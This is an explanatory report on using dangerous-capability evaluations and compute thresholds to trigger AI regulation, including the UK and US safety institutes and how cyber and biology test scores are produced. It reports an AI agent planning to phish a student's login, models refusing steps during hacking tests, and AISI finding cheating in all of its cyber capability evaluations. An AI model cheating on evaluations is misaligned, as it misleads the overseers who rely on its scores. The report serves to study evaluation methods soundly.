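# Using dangerous-capability tests as triggers for AI regulation: which results can be trusted, and what government safety institutes contribute

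## What it means to regulate a model by its test results

A capability threshold is a rule that subjects an artificial intelligence (AI) model to stricter requirements once tests show that it can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack or guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. A regulator might require outside audits, tighter security or reports to a government agency. Up to January 2025, officials mostly identified the most powerful models by the number of arithmetic operations used to train them. That number measures how much a developer put into a model and only indirectly indicates what the model can do.

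In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) judged thresholds based on test results a promising way to regulate AI. In September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI, Governor Gavin Newsom had asked three scholars how the state should govern the technology. Their working group left open which tests are trustworthy enough to use in law, but suggested that two government testing bodies, one British and one American, might help settle the question.

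### Frontier models, thresholds and evaluations

The rules discussed here apply to frontier models, meaning general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. In March 2025 these included OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) used the term for highly capable models that could pose severe risks to public safety, and acknowledged that their wording was too imprecise for a regulation. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) adopted a UK government definition that covers general-purpose systems that match or exceed the most advanced models, whether or not they are dangerous. An earlier version of that definition referred to "today's most advanced models", and removing "today's" lets the frontier move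 as models improve.

A law that sets a fixed level of danger will come to cover models well behind the frontier as the technology spreads. The UK's AI Security Institute found that two leading open-weight models of 2026, whose trained parameters anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tests as the best closed models of four to seven months earlier. So a hacking ability that only the leading companies' models have in January may well be available in a free, downloadable model by the summer.

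A threshold is a simple decision rule. An authority measures some quantity and gives closer scrutiny to whatever lies above a set value. For instance, US banks with $250 billion or more in assets count as systemically important and face heightened supervision by the Federal Reserve. Thresholds can also reduce obligations for those below them. US labour law, for example, exempts businesses with under $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that thresholds are crude, because most risks rise gradually while a threshold divides them at a single point, and because the rule has to use something measurable even where the underlying risk is not.

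A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test of whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. In one plain example, the UK institute put 101 microbiology questions to a series of language models released between 2021 and 2023. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 60% in two years. The AI Safety Institute (2024), as the body then called itself, described such question sets as broad but shallow, good for deciding where to look harder. It also listed more demanding methods:

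- In red-teaming, experts spend time with a model, probe its abilities and try to break its safeguards.
- Uplift studies compare what people can do with a model's help and what they can do with existing tools such as a search engine.
- Agent evaluations give the model tools and a goal and let it work with little supervision.

An agent evaluation does not always produce a clear score. In one demonstration, the research group METR instructed an AI agent to steal a volunteer student's login details. The agent planned the attack, researched the student accurately and drafted a convincing email, but failed to finish setting up an account to send it from. Anyone who wants to use that result as a legal trigger must first decide whether completing three steps out of five counts as a pass.

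### Four things a threshold can measure

Bommasani and colleagues sort the possible bases for an AI threshold into four groups and pair each with a rule from another field.

| Basis | Possible use for AI | Comparable rule elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Lighter duties for companies with few employees | US workplace-safety rules partly exempt employers with at most 10 workers from keeping injury logs |
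| Cost | Stricter duties above a set amount of training computation | The US Clean Air Act requires permits for facilities that could emit 100 tons of a regulated pollutant a year in listed industries, or 250 tons in all others |
| Model | Stricter duties for models that do well on tests of finding software vulnerabilities | US consumer law limits lead to 100 parts per million in any accessible part of a product for children aged 12 and under |
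| Impact | Stricter duties for models with many commercial users | The EU's Digital Services Act puts greater scrutiny on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU |

The lead limit is the closest parallel to a capability threshold, but an imperfect one. A laboratory that tests a toy measures the poison itself, and a second laboratory should get nearly the same figure. A score on a hacking test is only a proxy for harm, because the harm also depends on who gets hold of the model and how well the targets defend themselves. The score can also change with the tools and time that the tester allows. The lead rule therefore shows that legislators can regulate a product by test, but it gives little help when the test itself is in dispute.

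The working group's default advice is to choose a measure that fits the law's aim. A state that wants to protect start-ups can exempt companies by headcount or revenue. If the worry is large-scale disruption from models that much of the economy relies on, the number of users is the natural measure. A law against the misuse of particular abilities should sort models by their results on tests of those abilities.

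The group then identifies practical problems with some of the options. A rule based on company size could miss small firms that build influential and risky models, such as the Chinese company DeepSeek, while covering huge companies from other industries that are only trying AI out. Training computation should not be the only trigger, though it may serve as an easy first filter. Test results exist only once the model does, so a developer who learns that a model is over the threshold cannot go back and choose the training data differently. However, outsiders can rerun a test to check what a developer reports. This matters because if companies decide for themselves whether a rule covers them, hardly any may say it does, as happened with an earlier AI law in New York.

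### Compute, capability and risk

Policy papers on AI use the word "threshold" for three different measures, and Koessler and colleagues set out how they differ.

A compute threshold is based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic, that a developer used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since rescinded, used 10<sup>26</sup>. A capability threshold is based on what the finished model can do. A risk threshold limits the combined likelihood and severity of harm.

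Other industries have long used risk thresholds. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. A similar threshold for AI might require that a model not raise the likelihood of criminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points.

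In principle this is the best of the three measures, because it addresses what people care about. But nobody can yet estimate such probabilities reliably for AI. Aircraft engineers can work from failure records and well-understood parts, while anyone making an estimate for a new AI model has to guess at attackers' intentions and the effect of a tool that no one has used before. Companies also have a reason to produce low estimates when their products depend on them.

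Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using a limit on risk to help set a capability threshold, then basing day-to-day decisions mainly on capability. Suppose a government decides that a model may add at most one percentage point to the yearly chance of a cyberattack costing $1 billion. Analysts would build a risk model of the steps that lead from the AI model to the damage, estimating how many people would attempt such an attack, what stops them now, how much the AI would help at each step, and what its safeguards would block. They would then work out how skilled at hacking the AI would have to be for the added risk to exceed one percentage point. That skill level would guide where the capability threshold is set, but would not determine it automatically.

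Basing a capability threshold on a risk model gives it a justification that a round number on a benchmark lacks, but the threshold then depends on every guess in the risk model.

### What the California report left open

The wording of the California report's passage on test results is slightly misleading. It refers to thresholds based on "risk evaluation results", but its examples, a model's performance at carrying out cyberattacks and at generating child sexual abuse material, are measurements of capability. Koessler and colleagues' term for such thresholds is "capability thresholds".

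It argues that policies that try to manage risk by changing what developers do usually aim to prevent malicious people from misusing models, to limit the social harms of widespread use, or both. It calls thresholds based on evaluation results "promising" for the first aim and thresholds based on evidence of a model's actual footprint promising for the second, though both have practical issues. The main issue for evaluations is that it is unclear which ones are trustworthy enough. Pre-deployment testing by the US and UK institutes, meaning tests on a model before its developer releases it, "may provide some guidance on this". It adds that agreement could also come from the safety frameworks in which AI companies publish their own capability limits, ideally with outside auditors to hold every company to the same standard.

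It was reasonable to make such a cautious claim. The UK institute itself had written in February 2024 that safety testing was a new science with virtually no established standards of best practice. Standards are still being developed, and the US institute is taking public comments until February 22, 2027 on a NIST draft about how to run uplift studies.

"Sufficiently trustworthy" also covers several requirements that can fail separately. For example, a law might apply to any model that scores 60% or more on the microbiology questions.

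The score may be inaccurate. One tester might measure 55% on a model, while another with better prompts measures 75%. If the legal threshold lies between those scores, the law would treat the same model in opposite ways depending on who tested it.

Even an accurate test score may not show whether a model is dangerous. A model may answer exam questions well and still be of no use to someone trying to grow a pathogen in a garage.

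The regulation has to specify who may produce the test result. The developer knows the model best but has the most to lose from a high result. A government agency has no product to sell, but it may lack staff, computing power or access to the model.

The last question is what should follow from a test result. A result that justifies a closer look may be far too weak to justify keeping a product off the market. How much trust a test needs depends on what the law does with the result, so this question affects all the others.

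### The two institutes

The British and American governments announced their AI safety institutes in November 2023, the month of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, describe these two and a Japanese counterpart as technical government bodies whose work centres on safety evaluations and who have no regulatory powers. The British institute's founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is not a regulator, will not certify any system as safe and is not responsible for release decisions. The institute also cannot demand access to a model, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it still relies on the companies' goodwill.

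The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It also works through voluntary agreements with developers, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks. It has no power of its own to block a release, although Executive Order 14409 now singles out some models by a classified threshold of cyber capability. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), contrasts this with road safety, where a federal agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the data and uses it to set national standards. Of these jobs, the AI institutes do the testing and some of the publishing. The American institute receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget.

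Both have changed their names, which can make the record hard to follow. The British body began in April 2023 as the Foundation Model Taskforce, then became the Frontier AI Taskforce that September and the AI Safety Institute in November. It has been the AI Security Institute (AISI) since February 14, 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the last change reflected a focus on weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and that the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said the institute's work would not change.

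The American body has had three names. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, the name used in the California report, and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. In June 2026, when it still had that name, a House committee advanced a bill to put the center into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", which the White House announced in its *Fact Sheet* (2026). By October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) was using the present name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

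## Why test results are used together with training compute

A capability threshold can only apply to a model that someone has tested. Thorough tests are expensive, and there are too many models to test them all. In 2017 only two models had taken more than 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, by Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, counted over 200 by 2025. A law that relies on test results therefore needs a cheaper way to choose which models to test, and the usual proposal is to use training compute.

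### Seven criteria for choosing a measure

Bommasani and colleagues judge any quantity that a law might use by when people can know it, how easily and consistently they can measure it, and whether outsiders can verify it. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, propose four more criteria in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, their comments to the California group. These are how closely the quantity follows the risk (risk-tracking), how hard it is to evade, how clearly a company can tell whether the rule covers it, and whether the quantity stays accurate as the technology changes.

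| Criterion | Training compute | Results of dangerous-capability tests |
|---|---|---|
| When people can know it | Before training starts, as an estimate | During or after training |
| Measurability | Cheap to calculate, though there is no industry standard | Expensive, and experts disagree about methods |
| Outside verification | Possible from data-centre records | Possible with access to the model and the skill to test it |
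| Risk-tracking | Loose | Closer, but still indirect |
| Resistance to circumvention | Good for the largest models, weaker for models built from other models | Weaker, because a developer can choose the tests or aim for a low score |
| Clarity | High, since most models fall well to one side of the line | Lower, since a company may not know until the tests are over |
| Flexibility | Poor, because the number needs regular revision | Better, though individual tests go out of date |

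Test results track risk better than training compute does because they measure something closer to the harm. Heim and Koessler (2024) explain in *Training Compute Thresholds* that more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to mean greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to mean more risk. Each link is loose, so compute is a very crude guide to risk. For example, AI tools for specialised biological tasks need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models, yet some could help someone design a pathogen. A test result depends only on the last link, between ability and risk.

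Training compute can trigger duties earlier than test results can, because developers can estimate it in advance from the model's design and the amount of training data. They plan large training runs carefully because of the expense. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP cost about $70 million in 2024. Test results arrive too late for duties that apply before or during training, such as telling the government about a planned run or protecting the unfinished model from theft. If developers had to guard a model only after it passed a hacking test, thieves could already have had months to steal it. Researchers have tried to forecast test results before training, but the forecasts disagree too much to be reliable.

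Compute is also easier to measure. An Nvidia A100, an AI chip, can perform up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10<sup>20</sup> in a week. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would occupy some 530,000 of these chips for a week at full speed. There is some dispute about what to count. Heim and Koessler would leave out fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, because it usually adds only about 1% to the total, while the EU's AI Act includes it. But they also say that fine-tuning and similar improvements can raise a model's abilities by as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would, so a count that leaves them out can miss large gains in ability.

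Experts disagree about whether test results or training compute are easier to verify. Bommasani and colleagues favour test results, because an outsider can rerun a test, whereas checking a compute figure may require monitoring the developer's hardware. Heim and Koessler favour compute, because cloud companies could confirm how much a customer used without seeing the model's design or data, while anyone checking a test score needs access to the model and expertise that many regulators lack. Compute's advantage is still mostly theoretical. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that the EU, the US and the UK all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check.

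### How the two-stage design works

Heim and Koessler recommend using compute first and test results second, because each measure is strong where the other is weak. They reason that a crude measure should trigger only light and provisional duties, and that burdensome or lasting duties need better evidence. US environmental regulators follow the same logic at polluted sites, carrying out a full risk assessment only if the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level.

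For AI, the process would run as follows:

1. Before training, the developer estimates how much compute the model will need. If the estimate is above the line, the developer notifies the regulator and takes basic precautions, such as securing the model against theft.
2. After training, the developer or an outside tester checks the model for dangerous capabilities. The tests should include the fine-tuning and other improvements that the released version will have.
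3. The regulator compares the results with a capability threshold for each type of danger. These results determine which further duties apply.
4. If a result is below its threshold, the developer can drop the precautions that it took only because of the compute figure.
5. The developer repeats the tests at intervals and whenever it builds a new family of models on the same base.

Suppose a law sets a training-compute threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and imposes extra duties on any model that breaks into a simulated company network in at least half of its attempts. A company plans a model, Alder, that will take 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to train. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the computing would cost about $210 million, so the company knows well in advance that the law will cover Alder. It notifies the regulator, limits which staff can copy the model, and blocks detailed answers about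 pathogens until the tests are finished.

Alder then breaks into the simulated network in 14 of 20 attempts, which puts it over the cyber threshold. In a separate biology study, beginners who use Alder do no better than beginners who use a search engine. The company must restrict access to Alder's hacking abilities and pay for an outside audit, but it may remove the block on biology answers. Alder's training compute triggered the tests but has no further effect on the company's duties.

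Lifting a precaution carries its own risk, because a model's abilities can grow after the test. Pistillo and colleagues report that changes made after training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute. Arnold and Bernardo list the choices a legislator has to make about exemptions, including who grants them, what evidence the company must provide and how long they last. In Alder's case, a one-year exemption granted by the regulator would be safer than a permanent one the company gives itself.

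### A dangerous model below the line

The design leaves a gap because nobody has to test a model that falls below the compute line. In a second invented example, a small firm makes a model called Birch by training a free open-weight model on answers from a much larger one. This technique, distillation, lets a small model acquire much of a larger model's ability with far less compute. Birch takes 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train, 1% of the legal limit. The total would be higher if the law also counted the compute behind the larger model, but Bommasani and colleagues warn that the accounting for distillation is complex.

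Birch's users can also make up for its modest training by using more computation when they run it. Suppose Birch finds a working way into a certain network in only 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 60 fail is 0.95<sup>60</sup>, or about 5%, so the attacker has about a 95% chance of at least one success. The attacker can easily tell which attempt worked, and failed attempts use up little besides computing time. In practice a model may keep making the same mistake, so the gain would often be smaller.

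*Beyond Training* (2026) describes a hypothetical system that, by computing more at run time, needs only 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP of training to gain an ability that would normally take 10<sup>26</sup>. The paper found that no existing compute regime imposed any duty based on run-time computation.

How much this matters depends on how often models like Birch appear, and on whether they are the first to become dangerous. Arnold and Bernardo point out that when two models get the same run-time computation, the one with more training compute tends to do better. An attacker could also run Alder 60 times. Models like Birch are therefore more likely to reach a dangerous ability after the leading models than before them. This is consistent with the UK institute's finding that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tests. A training-compute threshold is thus fairly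 well suited to detecting a new danger, but much less suited to tracking it as it spreads to models trained with less compute.

There are several possible repairs, none of them complete:

- **Count run-time computation as well.** *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) argues for including it in any measure of a model's performance. But users decide how long to run a model, often after its release, so the developer cannot report a single figure in advance.
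- **Lower the line.** Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could leave a margin of about a factor of ten for future improvements. That would bring the line in the example down to 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which still misses Birch. A line low enough to include Birch would also cover many harmless models.
- **Set a lower line for certain fields.** President Biden's order used 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Pistillo and colleagues note that a developer could avoid this by mixing in enough other data that biology was no longer the main ingredient.
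- **Cover any model with similar abilities to those above the line.** This would include Birch in principle, but somebody would still have to test Birch to find out.

### Where the experts disagree

Pistillo and colleagues largely agree with Heim and Koessler. They call compute "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny", and want any compute threshold to come with a way to update it. They also consider the approach fair, because only well-funded developers can afford the largest training runs, so the duties mostly don't apply to universities and small companies.

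*Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, argues that if governments dropped compute thresholds and relied only on tests, every new model would need expensive evaluations that many start-ups could not afford. Most of that testing would go to models that almost certainly have no dangerous abilities. A regulator could instead test every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute, and raise that threshold if the tests found nothing dangerous.

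Sara Hooker, who led the research group Cohere For AI, made the best-known case against relying on compute in a 2024 essay. The group's policy summary, *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), argues that better data, algorithms and fine-tuning can all improve a model without more training compute. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images, and a year later other researchers did it with two cores and four graphics chips. The summary also notes that Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, a model more than 20 times its size. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because it counts parameters rather than compute, and a small model trained on a lot of data can still use a lot of compute.

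Cohere's other main objection, which also applies to capability thresholds, is that a model's risk depends on how it is used. A model that searches a historical archive can do less damage than a similar one that summarises hospital patients' notes, whatever their training compute or test scores. Cohere compares a compute threshold to judging electrical danger by wattage alone, without asking whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a loose live wire. This is a strong argument against using compute for every kind of AI risk. It has less force against Heim and Koessler's purpose, which is to find models that might help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. They agree that rules on discrimination or privacy should not depend on training compute.

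As an alternative or an addition, Cohere suggests a moving threshold that covers models scoring in the top few per cent on a regularly updated set of benchmarks. This could catch Birch if someone ran the benchmarks with enough computation. A cheap automated test might also avoid most of the costs Transformer warns about, since only the top scorers would need a full evaluation. But a ranking is seriously flawed as a safety rule, because some models will always be at the top even if none is dangerous, and a dangerous model drops out of the covered group once enough others overtake it.

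The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Cohere accepts that compute thresholds have some merit, and defenders of the thresholds agree that compute should not determine which safety measures a developer must ultimately adopt. They mainly disagree about how many dangerous models a compute filter would miss, and nobody has good data on that.

*Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, shows a similar pattern among experts. Of the 379 people invited, 166 responded. Most of those invited belonged to a network of AI policy experts run by the OECD, an organisation of mainly wealthy countries, and the rest were AI researchers outside that network. Respondents rated up to 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

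| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Compute thresholds should not be used alone to decide that a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| There should be capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be based on training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

The experts disagreed more about basing some thresholds on compute than about any other statement. Respondents from private companies leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while the others were in favour (0.79). Respondents supported capability thresholds but also agreed that the limits of current evaluations make such thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21).

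These results are only a rough guide to expert opinion. Just 116 people finished the survey, and about a fifth of those who gave their sector worked for private companies. The survey did not ask whether thresholds were a good idea. Experts might also trust training compute less now than they did when they answered in September and October 2024, when OpenAI's o1, an early model that relied heavily on run-time computation, had only just appeared.

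The publications that support the two-stage design also overlap considerably in authorship. Heim is a co-author of Pistillo and colleagues' article, Koessler led the paper on risk thresholds, and Schuett worked on both that paper and the survey. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than the same conclusion from separate groups would be.

In that paper, Koessler and colleagues address where to put the capability threshold, which the two-stage design leaves open. They recommend working back from a limit on acceptable risk. In Alder's case, this might lead the regulator to 30% or 80%, whereas the invented law simply set the threshold at 50%.

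Even with a reliable risk estimate, setting a risk limit would still require value judgements, such as how to weigh a model's benefits against its potential harms. The survey respondents moderately supported using risk limits in this way (0.56). They were evenly balanced on whether exceeding a limit should lead to a strict rule, such as a ban on release (0.00).

### Keeping a threshold current

A compute line goes out of date quickly. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, or tenfold in roughly 20 months. It is not even clear which way the line should move:

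- Better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it.
- Evidence that the models just above the line are safe is a reason to raise it.
- Cheaper chips bring more small companies above the line without making any given model more dangerous, so raising it would spare them the burden but might let risky models through.

Some researchers have proposed adjusting the figure for algorithmic progress, much as economists adjust prices for inflation, but there is no agreed way to calculate the adjustment.

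Capability thresholds last longer because they describe the ability itself, but they need updating too. Models may score so high on a test that it no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Better defences can also make the same hacking ability less dangerous than it was a year earlier.

Arnold and Bernardo identify three common objections to letting an agency make these changes and suggest a different remedy for each. Companies fear sudden new obligations, legislators worry that the agency will extend its powers, and the agency may lack the necessary expertise.

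A purpose clause addresses the fear of overreach by stating in the law what future updates may cover. In one version, the agency could add only models that are the most advanced in at least one field or that substantially increase the risk of a named harm. Another version tells the regulator to exclude models that it confidently believes pose little or no risk to public health and safety. Under the first version, Alder's regulator could replace the network test with a harder one or lower the compute line to reach Birch, but it could not use the same power to regulate ordinary customer-service chatbots.

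Reviews on a fixed timetable make changes more predictable for companies. Pistillo and colleagues cite a study of US federal agencies that found they were more likely to carry out reviews when they had a clear interval to follow. All the agencies studied said that reviews had improved their rules at least some of the time. Heim and Koessler want a compute threshold checked at least every couple of months, which is very fast for a government agency. The US Congress could let an agency put urgent rules into effect before taking public comments.

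The law should also name who makes the updates and give that body the staff, data and outside advice it needs. In the US, the law has to state explicitly what the agency may change, because in 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of judges deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws. The survey respondents strongly opposed leaving thresholds to AI companies alone (−1.43) and mildly opposed leaving them to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that also include academics, civil society and people affected by the risks (1.08). A law could require the named agency to consult such a panel before it decides.

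Bommasani and colleagues add that regulators need the power to change what a threshold measures as well as its value. If run-time computation keeps becoming more important, adjusting a training-compute threshold may not be enough, and regulators might have to replace it with a cheap screening test.

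## How a capability score is produced and what changes it

In the invented example of Alder, the regulator needed one fact from the cyber test, that the model had broken into a simulated network in 14 of 20 attempts. To get that number, testers had to choose the network, the tools, the computing budget for each attempt and what counted as success. With other reasonable choices, the same model might have succeeded 8 or 19 times.

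### One evaluation from start to finish

A test that supports a legal threshold should start from the harm that legislators want to prevent. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) describes how to design such tests for cyberattacks. Analysts describe a threat, such as a criminal group attacking company networks, and choose proxy tasks, which are smaller problems that require some of the same skills. They then decide whether to run the tasks automatically, with human supervision, or as an experiment in which people use the model. A limited search for good prompts and tools may be enough if the concern is unskilled criminals, but testing for threats from sophisticated attackers requires the best methods available.

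*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes one evaluation in enough detail to follow. The researchers, from AISI, the American institute, METR and several other organisations, wanted to measure how well a model could do tasks relevant to cybersecurity. They used Cybench, a public set of 40 professional-level problems from four hacking competitions. In these capture-the-flag challenges, the model has to find a weakness in a system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag.

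The researchers set the following conditions:

- The model could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes.
- A simple scaffold, the software around a model that lets it act, passed its commands to a Linux computer and returned the output. The model could run system commands and Python code.
- The instructions described the problems as cybersecurity tasks but did not mention an evaluation.
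- The model went through the 40 problems ten times, making 400 attempts in all. It could submit any number of answers and had no time limit.
- An attempt scored 1 if the model submitted the right flag and 0 otherwise.

The success rate was unexpectedly low, so the researchers read some of the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. In several failed attempts, the model had refused to carry out a key step, often calling it "too dangerous", or had given up halfway. Searching for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" found a few refusals but missed others that were worded differently. The score therefore depended on how often the model refused or gave up as well as on its skill, and an attacker who got around the refusals would have a more capable tool than the score suggested.

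*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* reports similar problems in 6,390 transcripts from AISI's own tests, including refusals and faults in tool use. Transcripts can also reveal cheating, which can make a score too high, and AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

Testers also need to record exactly which model they used. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint, or saved version, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated network that the earlier one had failed to complete. Even an unchanged model can perform differently from one hosting company to another, because some hosts compress it or reduce how much text it can take in. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore advises testers to record both the model version and the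 host. NAAIMES is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are the EU and nine countries, including the UK and the US.

### Four test formats

Capture-the-flag challenges are one of several test formats a regulator could use. The formats differ in cost and in how closely they resemble the harm.

| Format | What it measures | Example | Main cost |
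|---|---|---|---|
| Question set | Knowledge and reasoning in a dangerous field | Over 280 open-ended biology questions | Writing the questions and paying experts to answer them for comparison |
| Capture-the-flag challenges | Separate hacking skills | 95 tasks at four levels of difficulty | About $10 of computing per attempt with a large budget |
| Cyber range | Ability to link many steps into one attack | A 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Expert construction, and up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
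| Trial with human participants | How much a model helps people | Non-experts writing instructions for recovering a virus | Recruiting and supervising people, including a comparison group |

Question sets are inexpensive to rerun on every new model. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with PhDs or similar experience scored 38% on the institute's biology questions and 48% on its chemistry questions. Without those figures, a reader could easily mistake a model's score of 50% for a poor result. To test practical help as well as knowledge, AISI asks models to write full laboratory instructions, which an AI grader scores from 1 to 10. A score below 5 means at least one essential component is missing. AISI checked the scale by having some of the instructions tried in a laboratory.

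Capture-the-flag challenges are easy to grade because a flag is either right or wrong. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI built the advanced tasks in its suite with two security companies, Crystal Peak Security and Irregular. These tasks cover skills such as breaking encryption and exploiting memory errors. AISI acknowledges in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that even the hardest tasks test each skill in isolation, whereas a real attack links dozens of steps across many machines.

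Cyber ranges test whether a model can link the steps of an attack. AISI's range "The Last Ones" runs from first exploring a company network to taking it over completely, which the institute estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Testers can count complete takeovers or the average number of steps finished, and anyone setting a threshold would have to specify which. Each range is a single task, so even many attempts at it are weak evidence of how a model would do on a different network. As of July 2026, AISI described its ranges as having no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts.

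Trials with human participants measure misuse most directly. In an AISI study, non-experts wrote instructions for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and others with only the internet. The odds of writing feasible instructions were 4.7 times higher with the model, with a confidence interval of 2.8 to 7.9. If, for example, 20% of the internet group had succeeded, that ratio would put the model group at about 54%, with an interval of 41% to 66%. The trial measured written plans, but carrying one out in a laboratory takes further skills.

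A model's results can vary widely between test formats, even within one field. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 short, well-defined hacking challenges at least once. It succeeded 59% of the time in scenarios that required a whole attack. Against real software and hardware, it succeeded on 63% of attempts at easy targets, 30% at medium ones and 39% at hard ones, and it solved none of the most difficult "elite" ones. A law that put stricter duties on any model scoring "at least 60% on a cyber test" might or might not cover this model, depending on the test.

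### Turning attempts into a score

In the result for the 22 short challenges, a task counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once, while the 59% is an average. Such scoring choices can matter more than the difference between two models.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each task in a set, makes five independent attempts at each, and the tester calculates the score in one of three ways:

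- The average over all attempts is 20%.
- The share of tasks that it solves at least once is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 67%.
- The share that it solves in at least three of the five attempts is about 6%.

All three figures could come from the same transcripts. For hacking, the share of tasks solved at least once is often the most relevant, since an attacker can usually retry, as in the Birch example. The average is a better guide where a failed attempt sets the attacker back or alerts the victim. A law that says only "solves 50% of the tasks" leaves this choice to the tester.

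### How the computing budget changes the score

Testers usually limit how many tokens a model can use on a task, to save money and keep results comparable. The limit had little effect on scores while models got stuck early and made poor use of extra tokens. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported that models had become better at using extra tokens, at least for hacking.

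AISI and Irregular each tested frontier models released by the end of November 2025 on some of their private cyber tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns, each consisting of one round of action and response. Both let the models condense their earlier work so that they could continue after filling their working memory. The more recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

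AISI found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In its example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. If the rise were steady, each doubling would add about 5.4 points. The model would score about 17.5% with 10 million tokens and 23% with 20 million, so two careful laboratories using these different budgets could put it on opposite sides of a 20% threshold.

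The tests covered only cyber tasks, and AISI said the samples were too small to estimate success rates precisely. In June, a larger study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), compared three Anthropic models and three OpenAI models on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. Each model attempted each task five times under each set of conditions. The table shows the average gain from going beyond the largest budget that published tests typically use.

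| Benchmark | Subject | Typical largest budget (tokens) | Expanded budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Computer tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
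| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

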